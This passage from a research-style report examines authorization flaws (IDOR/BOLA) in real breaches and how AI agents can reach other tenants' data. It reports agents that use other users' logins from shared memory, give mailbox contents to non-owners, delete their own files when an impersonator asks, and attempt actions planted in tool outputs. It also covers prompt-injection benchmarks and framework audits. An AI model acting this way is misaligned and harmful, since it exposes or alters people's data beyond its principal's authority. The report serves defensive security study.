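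The privacy regulator alleges one violation for each of 9.5 million people, with a maximum penalty of A$2.22 million per violation. The legal maximum is therefore about A$21 trillion, which doesn't help estimate the likely penalty.

### McHire: a chatbot that did nothing wrong

Many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants through McHire, a website where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* reports that in June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on the chatbot and failed. They then found a way in through the ordinary website.

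The breach of McDonald's recruitment chatbot also involved two faults. A test account that nobody had used since 2019 still had the password "123456", according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). After logging in, researchers found that an internal API gave them access to every applicant's chats, according to SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*. The API accepted an application's identifier without checking that the account had any right to that application.

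The weak password let strangers into the test account, but the missing ownership check determined how many applications they could read. The check would have limited them to applications that belonged to that account. Without it, even if the password had been strong, anyone with a legitimate restaurant account could probably have read applications to every other restaurant.

Croft (2025) describes the records as 64 million hiring chats, though reports often give the scale as 64 million applicants. The number of applicants may be lower, since one person who applied several times could account for several chats. Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers viewed only five records and that the problem was fixed the same day. Nobody else is known to have used the flaw. The age of the test account does not show how long the API fault had existed.

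Paradox.ai called the oversight an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) questions this, citing security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. Those breaches are a reason to doubt the company's general security practices, but they are weak evidence that the same API fault exposed other customers' data.

Olivia collected information from applicants, but the failure was in the ordinary code that stored it and returned it to people who logged in, not in the language model. A security test limited to the chatbot would have found nothing wrong, because the researchers' injection attempts failed. Companies that add a chatbot or agent to a product therefore also need to test the APIs around it, including those the model never calls.

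### DJI: one owner's token, thousands of homes

The robot vacuum is the clearest example of an object-level failure among the four cases. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the device communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them using his own vacuum's security token. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

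The server correctly accepted his valid token but did not check which devices it covered. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the server that passed messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud. That server had no access controls separating one device's messages from another's.

The token gave Azdoufal access to live camera video, microphone audio and maps of people's homes, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. TechRadar adds that he could have controlled the vacuums, and that DJI's portable power stations were also visible. The missing check therefore exposed device controls as well as data, and affected more than one product.

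Azdoufal took his findings to the technology publication The Verge, which contacted DJI. Keller reports that the company had closed the gap by 11 February. Nobody is known to have exploited it, and no regulator is known to have penalized DJI or, in the McHire case, Paradox.ai.

The coding assistant helped Azdoufal build his app, but the authorization failure was in DJI's server. Okta, which sells login and access-control services, uses the case to warn about agents. It says the vacuum breach took nine minutes and an agent could reproduce such an exposure "in milliseconds". Okta cites no test for this, and its own figure of hundreds of API calls per minute implies that a single call takes a substantial fraction of a second. Okta's more modest claim, that an agent can reach whatever its credential allows, is correct.

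### Why companies found the flaws late

The requests in these cases looked much like normal use. A First American customer opened a document link, and a DJI owner connected with a genuine token. Optus said its attacker imitated usual customer activity and spread the requests over tens of thousands of IP addresses.

Error logs are less useful for detecting these attacks when a server doesn't check who owns a record. The joint advisory from CISA and its partners advises companies to log tampering attempts, and notes that "not found" and "forbidden" errors often accompany attempts to guess identifiers. But a server with no ownership check won't return "forbidden" when a caller requests another customer's record, and if records are numbered consecutively, few guesses will return "not found" either. Counting how many different customers' records each caller opens would be a better signal, although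 the Optus attacker's changing IP addresses would have made that harder.

Outsiders exposed all four flaws, but better detection alone would not have been enough for First American or Optus. First American's testers found its flaw months before Shoval's discovery became public, yet the company had not fixed it by then. Optus had already corrected the same error elsewhere, but not in the API that was breached.

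According to the advisory, such flaws are hard to prevent once software is in use. Each application has its own rules about who may see what, so companies cannot solve the problem by adding a standard library or security function. Scanning tools can help, but not all of them detect IDOR, and those that do may need custom rules. These limits support OWASP's doubts about automated testing more than MITRE's optimism.

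### Why one missing check exposes so much

The same code usually handles every record of a given kind, so a missing ownership check exposes all of them, and an attacker can use automated tools to collect as many as the server will return. The advisory gives this as the reason IDOR can be exploited at scale. It also describes a 2021 case in which several "stalkerware" apps, which secretly monitor people's phones, sent their data to the same servers. One flaw in those servers exposed messages, call records and locations from hundreds of thousands of devices.

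The number of reachable records is therefore a poor measure of how bad the programming mistake was. DJI's mistake was as basic as First American's, but DJI had thousands of connected vacuums rather than hundreds of millions of files. These cases became well known partly because they were large. Kaur's bug bounty sample includes narrower failures that rarely make the news, such as those that occur only after an object changes state.

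Like OWASP, the agencies recommend checking authorization on every request for sensitive data, and they also advise denying access by default. The Australian privacy regulator, in later advice published with its Optus lawsuit, also recommends authorization of requests for customers' personal information. It says companies should make someone clearly responsible for each internet-facing domain. Optus's unused API seems to have lacked that kind of oversight.

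The advisory also recommends random identifiers, as OWASP does, but warns against relying on them for security. Random document numbers would have helped First American considerably, since a customer with one link could not have guessed another, but they would not have protected documents whose links had already spread. Random device numbers would probably have made little difference at DJI, because the server could send a caller other owners' data without the caller naming each device.

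## How would an agent come to use another tenant's identifier?

In most of the bug bounty reports and breaches, a server returned or changed an object without checking who owned it. Such a server handles an agent's request like any other, so wherever no code checks ownership, we can expect an agent that puts another tenant's identifier in a tool call to read or change that tenant's object. These cases are little help in estimating how often agents will do this, because most of the people who made such requests were looking for a flaw.

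Agents differ from those people in two ways. First, an agent can send the wrong number while trying to do what its user asked.

The second difference is the interface. On the shop's website, a customer sees links to their own orders and has to go beyond those links to request a stranger's. An agent calls the lookup tool directly and can enter any order number. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), similarly notes that the model determines which requests go out under MCP, whereas a developer's program does so with a conventional web API. A missing check that years of ordinary website use never exposed could start to matter once the shop connects an agent to the same API.

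### Five routes into a tool call

*SAP* (2026), a method for producing training data on tool use, labels each argument by where its value came from. The main labels are the system's starting state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message and the model itself. An identifier can also come from memory several users share or from text an attacker has planted.

| Route | Attacker needed? | Do random identifiers help? |
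|---|---|---|
| The user types it | No, a typo is enough | Yes, unless the user has a real one |
| A document or earlier tool result contains it | No | No |
| Shared memory or a cache holds it | No | No |
| The model miscopies or invents it | No | Yes |
| Injected text supplies it | Yes | Only if the attacker cannot obtain a real one |

**The user types it.** In one exchange in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a model playing a customer gave an order number that nothing in its instructions supported. This did no harm because the lookup found no such order, and the agent asked the customer to check the number. In a shop that numbers its orders consecutively, the number would probably have matched a stranger's order.

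An agent may find the identifier in a document or an earlier result. A support ticket might quote another customer's order number, or a search might return several people's records. Agents routinely take an identifier from one result and use it in the next call. Kaur describes a US Department of Defense system in which one component gave out 2,000 identifiers of other users' files, and another returned the files without checking ownership. A person had to recognize what those identifiers were and decide to use them, whereas an agent working through a list of files might simply open the next one.

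Training may make this worse. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most language models learn to talk with one user at a time, so a model that handles several people's requests in one context cannot reliably track whose information is whose.

**Injected text supplies the identifier.** This is the only route that always needs an attacker. Gaire and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in documents, emails or tool outputs can change which tools an agent calls. They also warn that a model's own mistake about a tool's parameters can cause a security breach without an attacker. Xu and colleagues likewise classify tool-calling failures separately from prompt injection. They treat confusing instructions with content as the main cause of injection but only an aggravating factor in tool-calling failures. Defenses against injection would therefore leave most of the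 routes in the table open.

The other two routes, shared memory and the model's own errors, have the most published evidence.

### Shared memory and caches

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested what happens when an agent's memory mixes several people's login details. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put all 763 of the users' past logins into one store. For each task, the agent received the five most relevant notes. These notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required.

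Agents seldom used other people's logins that appeared in the notes. DeepSeek Flash, one of the models tested, used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with a single login belonging to someone else. It appeared without its owner's name, under a heading that presented it as a record from earlier sessions. All seven models now used it, each in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When the researchers restored the user's own login beside it, DeepSeek used the other person's login in one run and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. In a separate comparison, adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1.

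The danger was therefore greatest when memory lacked the right login but contained one plausible substitute. So and colleagues designed the harder case to isolate the effect of wording, and they do not present it as an estimate of how often deployed agents make this mistake. But retrieval from their shared store often failed to return the right login. For 79.5% of the required apps, every retrieved note belonged to someone else.

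A stored login is more dangerous than a stored order number. If an agent working for Bob signs in as Alice and requests her flight, a server that checks ownership allows the request because the flight belongs to the signed-in account. Only a comparison with Bob's own login session would catch the error. The agents rarely caught it themselves. After signing in to the wrong account, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in only 12 of 98 runs, and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

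An agent with shared memory can also apply one user's rules to another user's requests. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one user give a GPT-4o agent a reasonable local rule, such as that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent then applied such rules to other users' questions, which changed 57% to 71% of the results. These rates are high by design because the researchers chose related questions. No identifiers crossed between users, but the same mechanism could carry one across. If one user tells a shared agent that "the main account" means account 1042, the agent may use account 1042 for the next user who mentions the main account.

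*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, MemLeak, that traced leaks between simulated users to retrieval from a shared store of notes. Separating the store by user, filtering the notes by owner, and checking the ownership of search results each blocked this path.

A cache can return another tenant's data even when the request is correct. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT fault in which a canceled request left data in a shared connection, and the next user to get that connection received the previous user's response. An ownership check on the request would have passed, because the error happened after the check.

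### How often do models get arguments wrong?

The highest published rate of invented identifiers comes from *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026). Chethan sent 72 requests to factory analytics tools through an agent running Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented the identifier in 31 calls (43%). For example, it wrote "BOND-1" for a bonding station whose identifier was "S4". When the tools accepted only values from a list, it invented none.

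None of the 31 invented identifiers existed in the database, so the experiment shows frequent invention but no access to another tenant's data. According to Chethan, 27 of them returned empty results, which the agent took to mean that there was no data or no problem, and four caused database errors. Chethan cautions against generalizing the 43% figure, which comes from one model that had to guess names nobody had given it.

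Models seem prone to this kind of guessing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an earlier test in which models given incomplete requests tended to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter when they should have asked for it.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 calls from 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. Of these calls, 9,595 (7.9%) relied on something false about the agent's environment, usually a file or a piece of code that did not exist. But the paper's definition covers only calls that could not work as intended. It would exclude a call that opened the wrong existing file, which is the kind of error that crosses between tenants.

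Checks on the form of a call miss the same kind of error. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts wrong calls by where software could detect them. In one kind that passes such checks, the arguments were meant for one tool but also fit another. Suppose the shop's customer has an invoice numbered 1042, and the agent passes that number to the order lookup. The call passes the check because 1042 is a whole number, and the agent copied it accurately from the customer's own records, but the lookup returns a stranger's order.

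Agents also pass wrong values in customer service, where records belong to individual customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that, in failed runs with emotional customers, 12.9% of the identified faults were wrong tool arguments and 15.9% were misread intent. The 12.9% figure is not an error rate per call, and it does not show whose records the wrong arguments matched.

Voice agents can also mishear an identifier. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) built the test scenarios in *EVA-Bench* around confirmation codes and names because agents often mishear them. They point out that a code with one wrong character is useless but still scores almost perfectly on the usual measure of transcription accuracy. If the shop's order numbers are consecutive, an agent that mishears one digit ends up with another customer's order number.

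Once a wrong value has gone through, agents often fail to recover. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value of the right form. Of 516 answers that were correct without this change, 286 (55.4%) became wrong. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that larger models coped much better than smaller ones with empty parameters and wrong parameter names, but hardly better with wrong values. It tested models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1. An agent may also notice a stranger's name on an order more easily than an arbitrary wrong value.

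### An illustrative calculation

None of these studies measured how often an agent's ordinary calls carry another tenant's identifier, but a calculation with purely illustrative inputs can still show which quantities matter.

Expected crossings = N × w × m × u

N is the number of calls, w the share that carry a wrong identifier, m the share of those identifiers that match a real record, and u the share of the matching calls that reach a tool with no ownership check. For example, if 0.1% of 100,000 calls carry a wrong identifier, there are 100 wrong calls. If 90% of those match a real record, 90 remain, and if 2% of those reach an unchecked tool, the expected number of crossings is 1.8.

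The formula counts every match as another tenant's record, so it overestimates the risk of cross-tenant access. When an agent confuses two orders in one conversation, both will often belong to the same customer. The agent may then cancel the wrong order, but the request would pass any ownership check and no data would cross between tenants.

The 90% figure depends heavily on how the shop numbers its records. It is plausible for consecutive order numbers, but the share was zero for invented names like Chethan's "BOND-1".

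Now suppose the shop replaces its order numbers with random identifiers of the common type that contains 122 random bits. There are 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36, possible values. If the shop has a billion orders, the chance that an invented value matches one of them is

10^9 / (5.3 × 10^36) ≈ 2 × 10^−28.

Models do not invent values at random, but the shop generated the real identifiers at random, so any guess made without knowledge of them has the same negligible chance of matching one. A typo or a misheard character is just as unlikely to produce someone else's identifier. If all 100 wrong identifiers were invented, the expected number of crossings would fall from 1.8 to about 4 × 10^−28.

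A copied identifier matches a real object, however long and random it is. Suppose the agent copied 50 of the 100 wrong identifiers from documents, results or memory, and invented or garbled the other 50. With consecutive numbers, all 50 copied identifiers and 40 of the others might match, giving the same 90 matches as before. Random identifiers would eliminate the 40 but leave the 50, so expected crossings would fall only from 1.8 to 1.0. If 90 of the 100 were copied and these were the only matches, random identifiers would not reduce expected crossings at all.

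The misplaced invoice number is an exception among copied values. A random invoice identifier would not match any order, so the lookup would fail.

### Why independence is doubtful

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one applies to the calls remaining after the previous step. The 2% has to be the share of calls with a wrong but real identifier that reach an unchecked tool, which could differ from the share of all the shop's tools that are unchecked. For example, a developer who lets the model fill in the customer's number creates more chances for a wrong identifier and has probably also left out a proper check. If calls with wrong identifiers were five times as likely as other calls to reach an unchecked tool, there would be 9 expected crossings instead of 1.8.

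So and colleagues avoid this problem by making each step in their calculation conditional on the last:

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B].

E means that another user's login reaches the prompt, B that the agent acts with it, and S that the other user's account changes. In the results, E was nearly universal, but B followed in at most 5% of ordinary retrieval runs, so assuming that an agent will use a login it has seen can be badly misleading.

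The expected number of crossings does not depend on whether separate calls are independent, but the range of likely outcomes does. If crossings occurred independently, a shop with an expected 1.8 crossings would have about a 17% chance of seeing none (e^−1.8). If instead all 90 wrong calls went to one tool, and there was a 2% chance that this tool had no check, the expected number would still be 1.8, but the shop would have a 98% chance of no crossings and a 2% chance of 90.

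Agents' errors seem to cluster. Shan and colleagues found at least one mistake in 43.9% of runs, and the failed runs among these averaged 5.3 mistakes each. If the same number of mistakes had been spread independently over runs of average length, about 90% of runs would have contained at least one. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, but agents also repeated their errors.

One failure can lead to another. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied AppWorld agents whose code had stopped partway through a series of changes. They estimate that about a quarter of these interruptions led to a harmful recovery. Most of these recoveries repeated an action, but some deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Shared memory would make failures cluster even more, because one note with the wrong owner can turn up in many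 later conversations.

### Where the comparison with human attackers is weak

Models copy most identifiers correctly. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 555 customer service and business tasks, and the systems completed between 64% and 84% of them under strict rules. They could not have done so if they had often looked up the wrong records. Where a task prohibited something, such as sending another party's identifiers, the systems complied in 91.2% of trials. The prohibitions also covered forbidden tools and changes to protected records, so the other 8.8% is not a rate of tenant crossings.

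Some models are also more careful than others. When So and colleagues presented another user's login as a note about an earlier session, without naming its owner, Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 20 of 35 runs. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 never did, but both used the same login in most runs when the heading presented it as a ready-to-use record. An unverified claim could also override correct labels. When the researchers added a claim that pointed to a named person's account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10.

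The more important objection is that many tools call APIs that already check ownership and refuse a request for another tenant's object when it is made with the customer's own delegated credential. AppWorld works this way for changes to accounts, and in 500 runs without stored logins, no agent acted in another user's account. An agent that uses a service credential usually loses this protection.

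An agent's honest mistake also usually exposes only one record, or a few if it repeats the error, whereas a person who finds a missing check can go on collecting records. Past breaches are therefore a poor guide to how much data an agent would expose by accident, though they remain a good guide to what an attacker could do through an agent whose tools lack checks.

Given these objections, we should expect fewer crossings between tenants, and almost none through a well-protected API. But a tool that doesn't check authorization will still accept the wrong identifier if it receives one.

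### What should happen to the six families

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) claims that the whole range of web vulnerabilities has counterparts in agents' memory. All six of Kaur's BOLA families have counterparts in agents, but their shares of failures should change. In the table, "larger" and "smaller" compare a family's expected share of confirmed agent failures with its share of Kaur's bug bounty sample.

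| Family | Agent counterpart | Expected share | What would refute this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reference | The agent looks up an order whose number the user or the model got wrong | Similar | A share clearly outside Kaur's range of 27–48% |
| Action-level | The agent cancels or edits a stranger's order | Smaller | A share of 42% or more |
| Tenant isolation | One company's agent reaches another company's data | Larger | A share of 8% or less among agents that serve many companies |
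| Workflow-context | The agent reuses a record after its user has lost access | Larger | Agents with long-term memory show no more stale access than agents without it |
| Chained disclosure | The agent copies an identifier from one result into the next call | Larger | Logs show that few of the wrong identifiers had appeared earlier in the agent's context |
| Object rebinding | The model fills in the field that states who owns the record | Larger | Audits find that tools almost always take the owner from the login session |

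Chained disclosure has the strongest case for becoming more common with agents. It made up under 5% of Kaur's sample, perhaps because a person has to notice a leaked identifier and then find somewhere to use it. Agents routinely pass identifiers from one tool to another. Object rebinding should become more common wherever a tool's definition requires the model to specify a record's owner.

Tenant isolation failures should increase where one agent service uses one credential or one memory to work for many companies. In 2025, the MCP server of Asana, which makes project-management software, exposed data across this kind of boundary. The prediction for workflow-context faults is the least certain because it rests on reasoning alone. If an agent remembers a record or works on a task for hours, there is more time in which its user's access might end.

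Action-level faults should make up a smaller share because agents usually look up a record before changing it, and many products require a person to confirm changes. In the hardest test by So and colleagues, the seven models used another person's account in 209 runs and changed something in it in 75 of them. The other runs mostly involved reading or failed attempts, though the audit misses changes an agent later reversed. Direct reference should keep roughly its present share, with fewer deliberate guesses at consecutive numbers and more mistakes.

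Changes in share will be hard to confirm from bug reports because researchers will again choose what to look for, so logs of ordinary use would be better evidence. The prediction about accidents would be wrong if investigators traced nearly all crossings in such logs to users or outsiders who intended them. Direct access to tools would have added little if customers had already been misusing nearly all the unchecked tools through the ordinary website.

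A company could test for accidental crossings between tenants more cheaply by using invented customers and tools that have no ownership checks. With the illustrative inputs, 100,000 calls would produce about 90 crossings. If 100,000 ordinary calls produced none, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 100,000, assuming independent errors. Agents' errors cluster, so a convincing test would need to spread the calls over many separate tasks and tools.

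## What have tests of agents and audits of their frameworks found?

In August 2026, a software developer ran a test similar to the experiment just described, using an invented shop and tools that had no ownership check. The main difference is that the requests deliberately named a stranger's order. In most published tests, someone likewise asks for data they have no right to, or plants instructions to retrieve it, and the tester tallies what the agent does.

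These tests count different events. An attempt is a tool call that the agent writes, whether or not a check stops it. A completed access is a call that returns or changes the record. A disclosure is a reply in which the agent gives the user another tenant's data. If a check stops every call, an agent can have an attempt rate of 60% and no completed accesses.

### A stranger's order in a test shop

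A developer who publishes as fissible makes Verdict, an add-on that puts an authorization check between an agent and a web application built with the Laravel framework. *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, by the software agency Pixelworx, describes a test in which the developer gave an agent one tool for looking up orders and another for cancelling them, then asked it to use each on an order that belonged to someone else. The developer ran the test on three models, with and without the check in the tools.

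Without the check, the frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused every cancellation but completed every lookup of the stranger's order. The title of the developer's own write-up reports 100 out of 100 lookups completed without the check and none with it. A smaller open-weight model disclosed the order less consistently. With the check, no model disclosed anything about the stranger's order, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

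A result of 100 out of 100 suggests a true rate above about 96% for those requests in that shop. It is weak evidence about other wordings, other shops or the mistakes that agents make without being asked for a stranger's data.

Pixelworx attributes the contrast to training that leads the model to treat cancellations, but not lookups, as harmful. Another possible explanation is that an agent often looks up an order before cancelling it, and the lookup may show whose order it is. The model can then refuse to cancel, but it has already read the record. If so, some of the refused cancellations included a completed read. Logs of the tool calls would show which explanation is right.

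Pixelworx also concludes that better training did not shrink the gap, but three models are too few to support that conclusion. Sonnet 5 and the open-weight model differ in more than their safety training, and a weaker model may disclose less because it more often fails to use the tool properly.

The zero with the check is less surprising, because the check is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The test mainly confirms that the developer connected it correctly. In a demonstration shop that fissible also publishes, the lookup tool searches only the signed-in customer's orders. When a customer, Alice, asks for Bruno's order, the search finds nothing and the tool refuses. Alice and Bruno both bought the same lamp, and when she asks for every order containing it, the tool returns only hers. In one recorded run, the model then described Alice's order as Bruno's, which was wrong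 but disclosed nothing about him.

In a separate demonstration in *Laravel Tutorials*, Raftopoulos used the same fix. He limited the order lookup to the signed-in user, and credits that step with closing the leak. As fissible points out, the fix only restricts the agent to what the user may reach, so injected text could still make the agent refund the wrong one of Alice's own orders.

### Requests from people who do not own the data

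In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) saw a similar contrast between reading and changing. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to group chats, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Each agent had an owner, and a request from anyone else for the contents of a mailbox met the confused deputy condition.

One agent, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, gave a researcher the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but included it when the researcher asked for the emails themselves. Disclosure depended on how the request described the data rather than on who was asking.

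The agent that disclosed the Social Security number later refused to alter a bank account number in one of the same emails. This resembles Sonnet 5's refusal to cancel an order, but the researcher had asked the agent to bypass the mail program and edit the program's stored files directly. The agent gave that as one reason for refusing, so it might have made the change with a normal editing tool.

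Other changes did go through. One agent wiped its own email setup at the request of someone who was not its owner. It also deleted its memory and configuration files when asked by a researcher whose display name matched the owner's. The agent had detected this impersonation in a group chat by comparing permanent user IDs, but in a new private chat it relied on the display name.

Refusals also varied between agents with the same model. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request from a researcher to move a file, and only one of them refused.

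Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the refusals, because several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases therefore show that agents can disclose data to the wrong person, but they are weak evidence that agents protect that data from changes.

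### Two tenants in the model's input

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested a tenant boundary by putting two tenants' documents in the model's input. The user asked only about the first tenant. The second tenant's document contained a secret marker, and planted text told the model to reveal it. Any reply containing the marker counted as a disclosure.

One test ran eight cases on each of two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, for 16 trials per defense. With no defense, the secret marker appeared in 3 replies. It appeared in 9 when the outside text was wrapped in boundary markers and the model was told to treat it as data. The evidence that the wrapping did harm is weak, because a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time if the wrapping made no difference, but the result does show that such labels can fail badly.

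When code removed the secret before the model saw the text, none of the replies contained it. The design almost guarantees this result, because the model could have included the secret only by inventing the same marker.

In another part of the benchmark, text returned by a tool contained an instruction to take a forbidden action, such as sending an email to an outsider. With no defense, the models wrote the forbidden action in 15 of 16 trials. These were only attempts, because no tool ran. The two attacks differ too much for a close comparison, but these small models did not share Sonnet 5's reluctance to make changes. That reluctance probably depends on a model's training, and a company can't assume every agent has it.

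Alpay and Alpay also give a formula that separates what the model tries from what the system carries out:

R_exec ≤ r × [q × p_open + (1 − q) × δ]

R_exec is the probability that the system carries out a forbidden action. The forbidden item is still visible to the model with probability q, in which case the model proposes the action with probability p_open. If the item is hidden, δ is the highest probability that the model invents it anyway. The part in square brackets is therefore an upper limit on the attempt rate. The factor r is the largest share of forbidden proposals that a later check misses.

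Removing another tenant's record from the input lowers q, while checking the tool call lowers r. Without a later check, every attempt goes through, so r is 1. For reads, a filter on the agent's reply can stop a disclosure, but only after the model has read the record.

### What agent frameworks check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent security researcher, audited the public source code of software that developers use to build agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Zuvic examined whether the software checks the values in a model's tool call against what the caller may do, and blocks the call if no rule permits it.

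None of them does this by default. All of them control which tools the model can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. (The term has nothing to do with Hardy's capabilities.)

LangChain finds the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and then runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but the value that code returns can't block the call. They can also add a human approval step, though LangChain doesn't require one. LlamaIndex works similarly and asks for approval only if the tool's author wrote that step.

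A fixed list of permitted actions and the API key's permissions also limit what Stripe's toolkit can do. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit the code that Stripe runs on its own servers.

To confirm the finding, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call against a simulated payment system. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

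This is a design choice more than a bug, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a specific vulnerability. A general-purpose framework can't determine on its own that a shop's orders have owners, so the developer has to supply that rule. But the framework could block sensitive tools from running until the developer does.

The audit also covers only the framework, which is just one place where a check could run. A product built on LangChain can still keep customers' data separate if its tools, or the servers behind them, check ownership. The audit shows what developers have to add, but not how many have failed to add it. It also focuses on payments and other actions, and leaves out the simple lookups that Sonnet 5 readily completed.

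### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted unauthorized actions in response to requests planted in text. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the actions in every trial, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

The difference between the groups is large, but Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for it, and both groups contain models with high rates. The grouping is based on the assumption that companies prefer cheap models for agents that handle many requests, not on data about which models they use.

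The wording of the planted text also affected how often models attempted the forbidden action. When the text presented that action as a necessary part of the user's task, GLM-4.7's attempt rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000 and Mistral Large's from 0.027 to 0.459, so a low rate under one kind of attack does not guarantee a low rate under another. The rate for Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, rose from 0.320 to 0.520 in English but fell from 0.240 to 0.040 in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that formatting problems, rather than better resistance, may explain the Spanish result.

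These figures don't measure how often agents cross tenant boundaries. The test environment blocked real actions, every trial included an attack, and the attacks Mellafe Zuvic describes mainly concern payments and secrets, not other customers' records.

### ScopeGate and its limits

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, runs after the model writes a call and before the tool acts on it. It allows the call only if

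t ∈ T, x_k ∈ A_k for every restricted argument k, 0 ≤ m ≤ L, and an idempotency key is present.

Here t is the tool and T is the list of permitted tools. x_k is the value the model wrote for an argument, and A_k is the set of values the operator permits for that argument. The amount of money m must not exceed the limit L. An idempotency key is a unique label that helps prevent the same action from running twice. ScopeGate applies the last two conditions only where the operator's rules call for them, and it refuses the call if anything is missing or causes an error.

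The operator writes all these rules in advance, and the model can't change them. Mellafe Zuvic considers this essential, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt any permissions the model wrote.

ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set, which included altered account names and malformed amounts. The set had earlier exposed a bug that let a prototype accept an amount that was not a number. In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with 9 malformed calls and 2 legitimate ones.

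In simulated payment tests, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5 Air and Latam-GPT each attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate calls is much weaker. It allowed all 10 in the main comparison, but a control that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still pass this test about 6% of the time. The same person also wrote both the control and the attacks on it. Because ScopeGate is fixed code, repeating an attack it already refuses adds little information. The main uncertainty is whether some untested kind of input gets through, and Mellafe Zuvic calls for wider testing by other people.

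ScopeGate has a more serious limit in separating one customer's access from another's. Mellafe Zuvic defines authorization as depending on the principal, but the published procedure only compares values with a list, without checking who made the request. That is enough for a merchant with one approved payout account. But if a shop listed all its valid order numbers, the owner of order 1041 could also open order 1042. To prevent this, the shop would need a separate list for each login session, drawn from its records of who owns which order, and ScopeGate would then be performing an ownership check.

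### Ordinary requests that reach the wrong account

In all of the tests above, somebody wanted the agent to do something forbidden. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents with customers who asked only about their own orders. It used the retail part of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark where one model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The agent can look up a customer by name and zip code, and the lookup returns the first match.

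Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code. They ran 87 tasks on agents built on 13 models, for 1,131 conversations per version of the lookup. The table shows results for customers who could give their street address when asked. The rows for full and partly hidden lists average the results with each customer listed first.

| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Disclosed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
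|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | Not possible | Not possible | 66.0% |
| The first match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| The first match, which is the right customer | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Both customers, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the customer's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

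When the lookup returned the wrong customer, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, for example by cancelling an order. In most of these cases, the agent had not first questioned whether it had the right account. The agents completed these accesses, though the accounts were fictional.

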